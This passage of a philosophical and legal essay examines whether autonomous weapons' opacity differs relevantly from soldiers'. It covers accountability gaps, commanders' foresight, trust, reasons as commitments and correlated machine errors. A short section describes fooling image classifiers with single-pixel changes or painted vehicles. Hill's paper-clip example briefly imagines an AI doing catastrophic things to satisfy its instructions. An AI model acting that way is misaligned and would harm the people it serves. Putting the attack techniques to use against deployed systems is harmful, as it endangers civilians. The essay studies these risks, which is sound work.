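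Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the state that used the munition is easier to hold responsible than any individual. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which states would answer for such harm. Victims who sue are unlikely to succeed. Human Rights Watch found that in the United States the military is immune from lawsuits over combat activities and over acts in foreign countries, and that its contractors have similar protection. Even if victims received compensation, the organisation would not call it accountability, because nobody would have been condemned or deterred.

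### The same gap, or one that should be narrower

Heller concludes from these cases that if striking the ambulance was an honest mistake, no court can convict anyone of a war crime, whether a soldier or a munition made it. In his view, an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that exists when armies use soldiers. That depends on whether the weapons will make such mistakes more often than soldiers, and Heller expects that in time they won't. He finds only one narrow gap unique to autonomous weapons, where a person is guilty but prosecutors can neither identify him nor place him in any military or civilian chain of command.

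His answer exposes a weakness in *Mind the Gap*, which defines a weapon's "criminal acts" as unlawful acts that would be crimes if someone did them with intent. By that definition, the soldier who hits the ambulance has also committed a criminal act for which nobody is criminally responsible. The answer works less well against Sparrow, whose aircraft does not bomb the surrendering column by mistake. A pilot who did the same deliberately would be guilty, so the case is not comparable to an honest human error. Heller would reply that no such machine exists, because autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only carry out the targeting rules that people gave them.

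Still, "the same gap" covers two different soldiers. One mistook the ambulance for a tank through thick smoke, after doing everything he reasonably could. He did nothing wrong, so there is no blame to assign when he goes free. The other did not bother to look, which was seriously wrong, yet the law of war crimes does not punish him either. If an accountability gap is a wrongful harm for which no person can properly be held responsible, only the careless soldier's case might be one, and even he may face a board of inquiry and lose his post.

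Heller's comparison therefore establishes equality in criminal convictions but doesn't settle answerability. After the munition's strike, the board can ask the officer why he launched it there, and he can tell them. If they ask why it mistook an ambulance for a tank, he can't answer unless someone has logged and examined what the network did. Accountability is more closely linked to explainability in matters of answerability than anywhere in criminal law, though a soldier asked why he made the same mistake may also give a false answer.

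Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, disputes the baseline. In a reply to Heller for the journal that published his article, she grants that a gap already exists and thinks it extends further than he says, but she denies that anyone should accept it as inevitable. The gap exists partly because the law mainly criminalises intended harm. Governments have also shown little will to pursue unintended harm to civilians, and many people believe that some mistakes are unavoidable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how blame disappears in a targeting process. The analyst who estimated the civilian casualties feels that his commander pushed him towards a low figure. The commander thinks he relied on good information and stayed within the permitted limit. Civilians die, and both the analyst and the commander can believe that someone else was at fault. Military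 AI adds more people to this process, including those who label the training images.

Bo expects the mental element to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk. Courts would ask how far the people involved could foresee and understand the danger of unintended harm. She also expects more cases about omissions, such as a failure to supervise. These are predictions, since nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving such a system when she wrote her reply. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. As aircraft became more automated, control moved from pilots to software, but people still tended to blame pilots for accidents. A good account of what the machine did might therefore help to clear an officer as well as to convict one.

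Bo is right that Heller's baseline describes how the law treats mistakes without justifying it. If careless soldiers escape responsibility for killing civilians, that is a poor reason to let careless users of machines escape it too. But a court that punished people for ignoring serious risks would also convict the soldier who didn't bother to look. Her argument would make the law stricter for both, so it doesn't supply the relevant difference that the original reply needed. Bo could accept this, since she thinks the comparison between humans and machines is misconceived. Explainability still matters to how judges assess carelessness. For the gunner, they can ask what a careful soldier would have seen from the same position. For the munition, they have to ask what a careful officer could have known about the network, which depends on how opaque the network was.

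### Foreseeing what the weapon will do

A narrower reply starts from this point but does not depend on punishment. On this view, opacity matters because the people who deploy a weapon have to foresee what it will do. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) derive this requirement from the wording of existing law. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the civilian harm he expects against the military advantage he anticipates, and take feasible precautions to reduce the harm. Bad luck and reasonable misjudgments do not break the law, but the commander must use the information he ought to have, including the characteristics of his weapon.

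With artillery, this mostly means considering factors such as wind, visibility and distance. Someone who uses a neural network has to consider how small changes in the surroundings could affect its output, how well it works when many vehicles and people are present, and what the enemy may do to fool it. Kwik and Van Engers think even a commander who knows the system's general purpose may struggle to picture how it will react in a particular place.

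Kwik and Van Engers nevertheless ask little of the officer. They think it unrealistic to expect him to trace an algorithm's workings when lives are at stake. He needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in his situation, and knowing how its inputs affect its outputs would probably be enough. The deeper explanation belongs in development, where engineers can look for weaknesses, fix the ones they can, and write instructions to deal with the rest. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a Patriot battery that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its designers had not looked hard enough for the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either. For the loitering munition, the test that replaces snow with grass could lead to a one-line order not to use it on snow-covered roads that carry civilian traffic.

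The timing matters because there is no later chance to catch an autonomous weapon's error. By contrast, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that the user of an opaque system that only identifies objects can still prevent a mistake from becoming a tragedy.

Kwik and Van Engers also argue that opacity can make intent harder to prove at trial. An American court convicted a trader named Coscia of using an algorithm to manipulate a market with false orders, and there was testimony that he had asked for an algorithm that did exactly this. If he had told it only to maximise profit and it had learned to place false orders on its own, prosecutors might have been unable to prove intent. Similarly, a commander or designer who knows nothing about how a network tends to behave cannot have intended or expected the results. Kwik and Van Engers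 conclude that high opacity would protect people by keeping them ignorant.

They see a related difficulty with causation. If wind carries a missile into an apartment block, most legal systems still treat the person who launched it as the cause, as long as a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. When nobody can tell whether the snow, the user's settings or enemy camouflage produced the 0.87, a court has no clear cause to apply the foreseeability test to. Bo also warns that a black box may make the causal inquiry impossible.

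More recent papers differ on how much general awareness of AI's faults should count against a commander. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue, much as Sullivan does, that operators cannot be sure a machine's outputs are lawful without knowing how it reached them. They add that some typical failures, such as poor performance in conditions the training data did not cover, are readily foreseeable, so anyone who operates these systems has to address them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* is more sceptical about convictions. It rejects the argument that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do, on the grounds that a system acting at machine speed may give him no warning before the harm occurs.

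These positions are compatible, since an officer can neglect his duty to take precautions without committing a crime. Human Rights Watch says command responsibility requires him to have received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The knowledge that neural networks sometimes fail is probably too vague for that. A test report stating that this network treats snow as a sign of a tank is much more specific. It would help him avoid hitting the ambulance, and it would make ignorance a poor excuse if he went ahead anyway. A rule about explanation therefore has to oblige developers to look for such faults, because if they only had to disclose the faults they had found, it would be safest for them not to look.

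This is a better argument for explainability than the one from punishment, but it supports only a limited requirement. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law of armed conflict. They want a commander to know before an attack how the weapon behaves and where it fails, and trials like those in the desert can provide much of that knowledge. Their argument doesn't show that soldiers are less opaque than weapons. A commander also has to foresee what his gunners will do, and he does so without knowing the causes of their judgments, because he knows how they trained and has seen how they follow orders.

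## The reply that soldiers share training and answer to a command

A platoon commander who sends a gunner to watch a road cannot see what the gunner is thinking, but he usually has good grounds for trusting him. The gunner learned to recognise vehicles on the same course as the rest of the platoon. He has orders about when he may fire, and he knows that his sergeant will question him if he does. Cherry (2020), in *Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the official American definition of command and control, under which a designated commander has authority over the forces assigned to him and directs them in carrying out their mission. An army can also assign a loitering munition to a platoon, but nobody needs to direct it after launch.

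If a commander knows what to expect from a soldier because of training and command, he can tolerate the soldier's opacity. He may have no such assurance about an equally opaque machine. That would be a relevant difference, and the parity premise would fail.

### Two kinds of trust

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on whether a person or thing is predictable and reliable, so it can apply to any piece of equipment. A soldier trusts his rifle in this way if it has always fired when he pulled the trigger. The other kind requires understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. They call these thin and thick trust in the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Thin trust means knowing what the other will do in familiar situations, while thick trust means knowing why he will do it, which also helps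 in new ones.

On this account, soldiers need thick trust in one another because battles change quickly and no training can cover everything. Suppose a gunner with orders to destroy tanks sees a tractor towing a broken-down tank, with children riding on the hull. No drill has prepared him for this, but his commander can still expect him to hold his fire, because the commander knows what the gunner cares about and how he understands his orders.

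Roff and Danks think that soldiers will not easily develop either kind of trust in an autonomous weapon. They have in mind a weapon that recognises changes in its surroundings and plans beyond its immediate goal, which they expected in the near future. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar place, which makes thin trust difficult. Thick trust is also difficult because the weapon has no beliefs or desires in the human sense, and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has instead. Armies also buy, issue and deploy weapons in ways that give soldiers no chance to learn about them. Paradoxically, the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its users can trust it.

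The loitering munition is simpler than that. It doesn't plan, and its weights don't change between flights, so it is closer to the rifle than to the gunner. Thin trust may be enough if the commander uses the munition only in conditions like those of its trials. Similarly, *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* accepts that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use such weapons, but denies that it supports any blanket conclusion about them.

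Thick trust has a problem too. If it means knowing *why* the gunner acts, and the parity objection is right that nobody fully knows this, the commander may be fooling himself. The gunner's own account of his values could be partly confabulated. But if the commander has watched him for months and seen him hold his fire whenever children were near, he can expect the same again, even though neither of them could say exactly what the gunner responds to. The best evidence for thick trust is therefore conduct, as it is for thin trust. With thick trust, the commander draws a broader conclusion from it, about how the gunner ranks his aims and not merely how he reacts to a certain kind of vehicle. Drawing such a conclusion from the munition's conduct is risky, because the network might spare every civilian truck and hit every tank in winter trials for a reason that no longer holds in April.

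Officers' own attitudes are closer to thin trust. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Paul Lushenko describes a survey experiment he ran in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly a hundred senior officers each read nine scenarios in which American forces used a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random. The officers trusted it more when people supervised it, when it rarely misidentified targets and when its use complied with international law, and much less when it carried out strikes autonomously. One wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". Nearly 500 officer cadets, whom Lushenko surveyed the following month, were more trusting and more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly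 if the technology contributed a lot to the mission. That is a warning against treating users' trust as evidence that a weapon deserves it. (Lushenko's officers were a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for the US military as a whole.)

Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust: give the weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs; train the whole unit with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions; and change how armies develop and buy weapons, so that everyone understands what they are getting. Handlers trust a dog that cannot explain itself because they have worked with it for a long time and know when it is likely to go wrong. Roff later told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that even the best autonomous system will not be used as its designers intended unless the organisation has prepared for it and trained its operators. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a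 paper from a British defence think tank, defines trust in AI without reference to intention or morality, but says that building it takes changes in command structures, culture and leadership as well as a reliable product.

*Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* (McFarland, 2022) says that diplomats' discussions concentrate on human control and hardly mention relying on trust in a system.

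### Confidence in a soldier and confidence in a weapon

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016), a law professor and former US Army officer, starts from a comparison that could support the parity objection. He writes that soldiers are and always have been autonomous weapon systems, because they have to use their own judgment in battle. No training can guarantee that they will obey the law of armed conflict, yet nobody doubts that armies may lawfully deploy them. Corn explains this by what he calls "compliance confidence". The law presumes that soldiers will exercise their judgment within limits set by a responsible command, and it gives the right to fight only to members of an organisation that can manage them in this way.

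An army builds this confidence in stages. Basic training teaches recruits to obey, which includes holding their fire when their instinct is to shoot. The unit's commander then continues their training and encourages both aggression and restraint. He can face criminal charges if he neglects these duties and his soldiers commit crimes.

An autonomous weapon goes through none of the later stages. Corn compares it to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat, so his new commander has to rely on the training others gave him. Even this comparison understates the difference, because the replacement starts to absorb the unit's culture as soon as he arrives. The weapon's commander must take its abilities more or less on faith.

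Corn would therefore have most of the work done before anyone fields the weapon. The army should define exactly what the weapon is for and where it may operate, the state should set standards that it must meet, and lawyers who understand the technology should review it. His examples show how much the place of use matters. A landmine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The Phalanx, a close-in weapon system for warships, can't distinguish friend from enemy either, but navies trust it without requiring explanations because hardly anything other than an attacking missile would set it off.

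Corn wants more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, for two reasons. The first is that people have flaws that nobody detects until it is too late, and he gives the example of Robert Bales, the American staff sergeant who massacred Afghan civilians in Kandahar in 2012. Experts should be able to examine and "debug" a weapon's software much more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person. The second is that the commander in the field cannot improve the weapon, so it must already have whatever his leadership would have added to a soldier.

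The argument about debugging does not transfer easily to neural networks, since nobody can find a fault in one by reading its weights. But engineers can show a network far more images than any gunner could sit through, so they can still collect more evidence about the munition than about the gunner. The argument about leadership doesn't depend on the technology. But neither argument implies that the munition must explain each strike. Once a weapon has passed, Corn would hold it to the same rules on the use of force as soldiers. He points out that soldiers in close combat judge quickly and cannot weigh civilian harm as carefully as a headquarters staff can, and he sees no reason to require more of a machine in their place.

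### What an army does to a soldier, and what it can do to a munition

Armies have at least six ways of controlling soldiers whose minds they cannot inspect: selection, drills, rules of engagement, supervision, debriefing and removal. Most of these have some counterpart for munitions, though some counterparts are better than others.

Selection keeps unsuitable people out of an army, and the counterpart for a weapon is testing and legal review before the army accepts it. Cummings, whose idea of certification Heller adopted, contrasted certification with human control in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Screening can in principle be stricter for machines, because an army short of recruits may lower its standards but can reject every weapon on offer. In practice, Corn notes, very few states have a robust programme for reviewing new weapons, even though a 1977 treaty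 obliges its parties to review them.

Drilling soldiers resembles training the network, at least on the surface. Both use repetition to produce a fast response without deliberation. But a drill usually begins with a rule that an instructor can state, such as "check for a red cross before you fire". Training adjusts the network to rely on whatever in the labelled images reduces its errors, which might be the snow.

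Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may use force. The munition's counterpart is a set of limits in its software: an area, a time window, a list of target types and the threshold of 0.85. As long as the software works, the munition will keep to these limits more strictly than a frightened young soldier would. But it can only follow rules about things it can detect. If the commander says that enemy crews have begun to surrender by opening their hatches, the gunner can apply this the same day. The munition cannot, because it has scores for tank, truck and bus but none for an open hatch.

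Supervision is probably the weakest counterpart. A sergeant beside the gunner can knock his arm away. An operator could watch the munition's camera and call off the dive if the designers have provided a link and the enemy hasn't jammed it. But he may have only seconds, and an autonomous weapon can attack without any action from him. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, as Corn summarises it, required designs that let people intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

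In a debriefing, a soldier says what happened and is told what to do differently. With a machine, people can replay the log, test the network and correct it. According to *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, the British defence ministry's rules also require them to assess a system continuously throughout its life, including before anything has gone wrong.

Removing a machine is simple if it is within reach. When the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators could walk up to it and switch it off. Defense One (2015) points out that a malfunctioning weapon beyond their reach might have kept firing until it ran out of ammunition. A software "kill switch" helps only if the communications link works and the weapon still responds to commands. Munitions that have not yet flown are easy to withdraw, but doing so is expensive because they all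 run the same network, so all of them must be withdrawn.

So the command structure still applies when machines replace soldiers. The main loss is conversation, through which a commander can tell a gunner something new in the morning and ask him that evening what he was thinking.

### Reasons as commitments

On the parity objection, that evening conversation is nearly worthless because the gunner may confabulate. Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, thinks this overlooks part of what people do when they state a reason. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), he argues that they often commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, as well as reporting what is in their minds.

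Suppose the gunner says he fired because the vehicle had a long gun, when he was really moved by an attack on his platoon the previous week. Giving that reason commits him to choosing targets by their guns. If he fires at a vehicle without one tomorrow, his sergeant will want to know why, and the others will think him unreliable. He has grown up among people who criticise such inconsistency, so he tries to avoid it by looking for the gun. His statement therefore becomes a fairly good guide to his next shot, even though it gave the wrong reason for the last one. Philosophers call this process "mindshaping". Peters notes that it doesn't change why he fired the first time. The commitment becomes an additional cause, which can reinforce or oppose whatever moved him originally.

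Software that explains a neural network does nothing like this. Peters's main example is LIME, a widely used tool that produces post hoc explanations. For the munition, it would work roughly as follows. The tool divides the camera image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records the tank score each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

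Here each *x* is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each *b* shows how much that patch raises or lowers the score. The tool limits the formula to a few patches, so people get a short list, perhaps "gun barrel, turret". The formula is valid only for images close to the original. The network never calculates the formula, and printing the list doesn't change the network's weights.

A system's mistaken explanation therefore stays mistaken until a programmer notices. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, trained on records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The system relies on ethnicity, but its stated reason is age. Because of the correlation, people could still predict many of its results from age, but they would go wrong with prisoners whose age and ethnicity don't fit the usual pattern. An official who gave age as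 his reason would have some motive to start going by age.

Peters doubts that developers would want to force a network to match its explanations. They use a complicated network because it is more accurate than a simple formula, and if the formula dictated the results, they could discard the network. He also sees a danger in tools that imitate human reason-giving. People trust a doctor's reasons partly because they assume she will stand by them, and they may extend the same trust to software, which cannot stand by its reasons.

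Peters also argues that a judgment someone can't explain may still have come from reasons that were once open to scrutiny. Someone who has practised a skill for years may respond at once and no longer remember the reasons, but he was conscious of them when he learned it, and his teachers could criticise them. Psychologists have also found that plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" can create something like instant habits, and military drills are full of such plans. A well-trained gunner's snap judgment could therefore follow a rule that his instructors chose for good reasons, even if all he can say is that it looked wrong. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

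He concluded only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than a machine's, especially where colleagues check one another's reasons. He knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

### What the follow-up experiments found

Peters's evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made. In a 2008 follow-up he cites, participants who had justified choosing a photograph of a face they had not picked tended to pick that face when they chose again.

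The more detailed evidence comes from *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), in which Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at Lund University to rate twelve policy statements on a tablet, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out each answer and confirm what it meant, while the other half also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone could change an answer. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. A second experiment repeated this with 232 people.

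Participants accepted 52 per cent of the altered answers as their own in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the second. Within minutes, they had switched to the other side of the scale on 73 and 67 per cent of the statements where they had accepted a false answer. After a week, the figures were 41 and 47 per cent. For unaltered answers, they were 12 and 17 per cent.

Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Participants who had only confirmed a false answer moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, and were still about 10 points from their original view a week later. Those who had argued for it moved about 30 points, and were still about 20 points away after a week. These figures are sums of estimates that Strandberg and colleagues calculated from both experiments together.

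This partly supports Peters, because people did shift towards positions that they had defended by mistake. But the comparison covers only the altered answers that participants accepted. Those who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so the two sets of accepted answers may not be alike. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, giving reasons made no significant difference. Participants who accepted a false answer did not shift significantly further when they argued for it longer, although those who corrected one did shift further towards it the longer they had spent on it. In an earlier study with faces, which the article cites, the change in preference had disappeared after a week.

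The experiments also did not measure what Peters needs. Take a participant who was fooled into supporting a state takeover of schools and argued that the state would share out money more fairly. A week later the questionnaire covered schools again, but it did not test whether fairness had begun to guide her opinions on anything else. She had stuck to a position, whereas the gunner has to apply a *reason* to vehicles he has never seen. The commitment was also weak, since for more than half of the false answers they had accepted, participants no longer took the new side a week later.

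The questionnaires also measured opinions, not conduct. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children, then looked for changes in their behaviour up to four months later. A significant minority came to believe the story. The study makes it plausible that a false belief about oneself can affect behaviour, but those participants had acquired a false memory rather than committed themselves to a reason.

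### Under fire, and after a single shot

Peters expects commitments to work best where other people notice inconsistency and object to it. He thinks they usually do work, because people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency in ordinary life. In battle, such accusations may instead be rare because a sergeant hardly ever sees the same gunner face two similar vehicles in similar light, and so has little chance to notice inconsistency.

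The gunner also has to remember his commitment when it matters. Peters grants that people fail to act on their own reasons, and the conditions Heller documents (exhaustion, anger, lack of time) are likely to make such failures common. A reason the gunner gave at a debriefing on Monday will probably influence him on Tuesday if he has a minute to watch a vehicle. If he has half a second, it will help only if he has practised it until it became a habit. Drills are meant to build such habits, but the biases Heller reports in experienced naval officers suggest that practice doesn't remove every unwanted influence. A gunner who has resolved to look for a gun barrel may still be more inclined to see one in the week after an attack.

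A soldier can also become more predictable while becoming less accurate. Suppose the gunner had been identifying tanks by a subtle cue he couldn't name, and was nearly always correct. When asked for a reason, he says he looks for the long gun. If he then starts following that rule, his commander can predict him better, but he may fire at trucks carrying pipes.

A commitment made after a shot achieves nothing if the soldier never fires again. If he destroys an ambulance on his last day of service and gives a false account of why, his good intentions don't help an investigator or a bereaved family learn the cause. A commitment made beforehand, however, may affect even his first shot. He could tell his sergeant at the morning briefing that he will fire only at vehicles with tracks and a turret. That is a promise, so it matters much less whether people can accurately explain their past decisions.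 The limits that an operator sets before launching the munition are comparable.

### Whether retraining could do the same work

If engineers discover that the munition responds to snow, they can train the network further on correctly labelled pictures of trucks in snow and tanks on grass. They could also paste the same vehicle onto snow, sand and grass and train until the background hardly affects the score. The network has made no commitment, but the result is similar to what Peters describes in people: after the correction, its decisions depend more on the features that belong in an explanation. The result may even be better than with the gunner, who can only say that he will try, because engineers can measure whether snow still affects the score.

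Peters could answer that people do this work. He compares a single person with a single machine and sets aside combinations of the two. He mentions only in passing that programmers might correct a wrong explanation. But the comparison isn't quite even, because his gunner doesn't regulate himself alone. He keeps to his reasons partly because a sergeant and a platoon will criticise him if he doesn't. If their influence counts in the soldier's favour, it is hard to see why the engineers' influence should not count in the machine's favour.

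Retraining a network is slower and clumsier than correcting a soldier with a spoken order. Someone first has to notice the fault and then find suitable images. Because the network uses the same weights for every category, a change that fixes its response to snow can also alter how it treats buses in rain. The desert trials tested the old weights, so the testers have to repeat them, and the lawyers may have to repeat their review. If a unit has spent months with the munition and learned where it fails, as Roff and Danks recommend, some of this knowledge will be out of date. The people around a gunner have usually heard him say that he will change his habits, but they will know that a network has changed only if someone tells them.

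## The reply that machines fail in different ways

Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, agrees with Zerilli and colleagues that people often rationalise their decisions afterwards, and that developers can make software at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. He still rejects their conclusion, because he thinks it matters what the opacity hides. Nobody can fully trace the causes of a human decision, but people have long lived with one another's decisions and know roughly what to expect. The hidden causes of a machine's decision might lead to something that no person would do.

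Hill's main example is the fear among some theorists that an advanced AI might turn the universe into paper clips if that satisfied its instructions, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. He argues that showing the AI can justify itself as well as a person can doesn't answer this fear, though he doesn't insist that the theorists are right. He makes the same point about discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but software may produce new forms of racism and new ways to hide them.

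Hill argues that how much transparency a class of decision-makers owes depends on how far its hidden processes are "stable, uniform, and safe". He thinks human processes meet this test better than those of AI, which changes quickly and comes in many kinds, so he concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency. He denies that this is a double standard, because he would apply the same test to people. If new kinds of humans appeared who changed as fast as software and cared as little about the rest of us, he would not entrust decisions to them either. He also thinks the relevant difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI and people had watched it long enough to predict it as well as they predict each other.

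Hill does not discuss weapons, but the loitering munition meets two of his three criteria rather well. It is stable, since its weights don't change between flights, while a gunner who has been awake for 36 hours differs a good deal from the same gunner after a night's sleep. It is also uniform. Hill is thinking of AI as a whole, which includes systems with different training data and goals, but a hundred munitions of one model all run copies of the same network, which makes them more uniform than any platoon.

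Soldiers aren't clearly safer than machines either, since fear, exhaustion and anger can make people act badly in battle. But a commander has been tired and frightened himself, so he can often guess when a gunner is likely to go wrong, and he has no comparable sense of when a network will. Familiarity is therefore the strongest part of Hill's reply for weapons.

It also means that a machine's explanation can mislead a commander more than a soldier's equally unfaithful one. Hill observes that plausible reasons can disguise the processes that ought to alarm people. If a gunner wrongly says that he fired because of the long gun, his commander may still suspect that tiredness or last week's attack had something to do with it. If the munition prints a sentence about tracks and a turret, the commander probably won't suspect the snow.

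### What makes people and networks go wrong

Many human errors have causes that other people can anticipate. A sergeant usually knows who hasn't slept and who has just lost a friend, so he can send the tired gunner to bed and keep the angry one away from prisoners. Expectation is harder to manage, because a briefing that warns of enemy tanks makes everyone who hears it more likely to think they see one, including the sergeant. But he still knows that expectations have this effect.

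A trained network can fail just because conditions have changed. Older defensive systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, but ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that no one can reliably predict how a trained system will behave outside its training conditions. For an image unlike any in the training set, the final formula still produces three positive numbers that add up to 1, so a burnt-out combine harvester must be scored as some mixture of tank, truck and bus. It may well score above 0.85 for one of them.

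Irrelevant cues cause a different kind of failure, as with the network that responds to snow. Gaps in the training images can cause similar failures. Bo notes that many states admit it is hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), changing a single pixel can be enough to make an image classifier fail. Attackers can find such changes with much the same mathematics that developers use for training, but they adjust the image instead of the weights. On a battlefield they would have to alter the vehicle itself, for instance with paint, which is harder than editing an image file. But a person would often notice nothing odd, and an alteration that fools one copy of a network will probably fool the others.

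These differences are not absolute. Decoys and camouflage fool soldiers as well, and a recruit may misjudge a vehicle he has never seen. Human errors also get into machines, because people choose and label the training images. If a tired worker labels enough fire engines as tanks, the network will reproduce his mistake. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that the technology may reduce human error but can introduce new types of mistake.

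### Whether they err on the same images

Experiments on object recognition allow a partial test of Hill's claims. Two observers may each classify 90 per cent of a set of images correctly, yet fail on the same images or on quite different ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers calculate *error consistency*. They begin with the agreement that would arise by chance:

*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

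Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two observers' accuracies, and "agreement" means that both are right or both are wrong. For two observers who are right 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. They then compare it with *c*ₒᵦₛ, the agreement they actually observe:

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ)

If the two agree on 91 per cent of the images, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

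Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced this measure to compare people with sixteen image-recognition networks. Both sorted pictures into sixteen categories, such as car, dog and chair, and people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, while others gave one object's shape the surface texture of another. On these mixed pictures, average consistency was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. Pairs of networks failed on the same pictures more often than pairs of people did. The highest score, 0.793, came from two networks of different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

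These results support half of Hill's claim. The networks failed in ways that people don't, but they failed in similar ways to each other, even though their designs differed considerably. People's errors were fairly similar too. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared adults with children as young as four, and found that children made errors on the same noisy images as adults, while networks failed on other images.

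Some of the gap may come from the measure. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two observers with very different accuracies cannot reach a high κ, and people's accuracies are usually closer to each other's than to a network's. They also calculated confidence intervals, which earlier work had left out, for a well-known set of results on 52 networks. The gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences among the networks did not.

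The networks of 2020 were also worse than people at the altered pictures. On silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75 per cent and networks 54. Better networks might therefore fail more like people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 newer models and 19 people on six distortions that the models had almost certainly never encountered, such as covering an object with stickers or rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of unrelated ones. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. But error consistency between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues think the models use many cues, very likely including the background.

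How closely a network's errors resemble human errors also depends on how difficult the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy, then compared people and models at each level. Models trained on both pictures and text came closest to the human pattern overall, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Among models trained only on pictures, the older convolutional type made more human-like errors on moderately distorted images, while the newer transformer type made more human-like errors on badly distorted ones. So a commander who finds a network's mistakes understandable in light haze can't assume they will be understandable in thick smoke.

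None of these experiments used gunners or military vehicles, and Xu and colleagues tested mostly older models. Still, the results make it reasonable to expect that a network as accurate as a gunner will make mistakes in different cases than he does.

### A hundred errors at once

Uniformity is an advantage when the network is right, but when the network is wrong, uniformity can cause a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault or condition produces many errors together. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. Average error rates are a poor measure of this risk, as a simple calculation shows.

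Suppose an operation requires a hundred decisions about whether to attack, each made by a different gunner who is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability of exactly *k* errors is

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* gunners out of a hundred. The average is 100 × 0.02 = 2 errors. Adding up the probabilities from *k* = 10 upwards gives 0.000034, so ten or more errors will occur about 3 times in 100,000 operations.

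If a hundred copies of one network replace the gunners, and all of them are correct in the same 98 per cent of situations and wrong in the other 2 per cent, the average is still 2 errors per operation. But 2 per cent of operations have a hundred errors each, and the rest have none.

In most operations the copies will look better than the gunners, who complete an operation without an error only 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). An army that tested the munition twenty times would have a two in three chance of missing the fault, even if it used a new, randomly chosen situation for each test (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

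Over many operations the two forces would make the same number of errors. But a hundred mistaken strikes in one hour are harder to deal with than two a day for fifty days, because nobody can stop after the second strike and ask what is wrong. Strikes that close together might also destroy an entire refugee convoy, or look to the other side like a deliberate massacre.

The example assumes that all hundred copies encounter the same condition at once, which is plausible for a swarm over one snowy valley. If the munitions are scattered along a front, some will encounter snow and others mud, and their errors will be closer to independent. An army can reduce the risk by limiting how many copies it uses in one place at one time.

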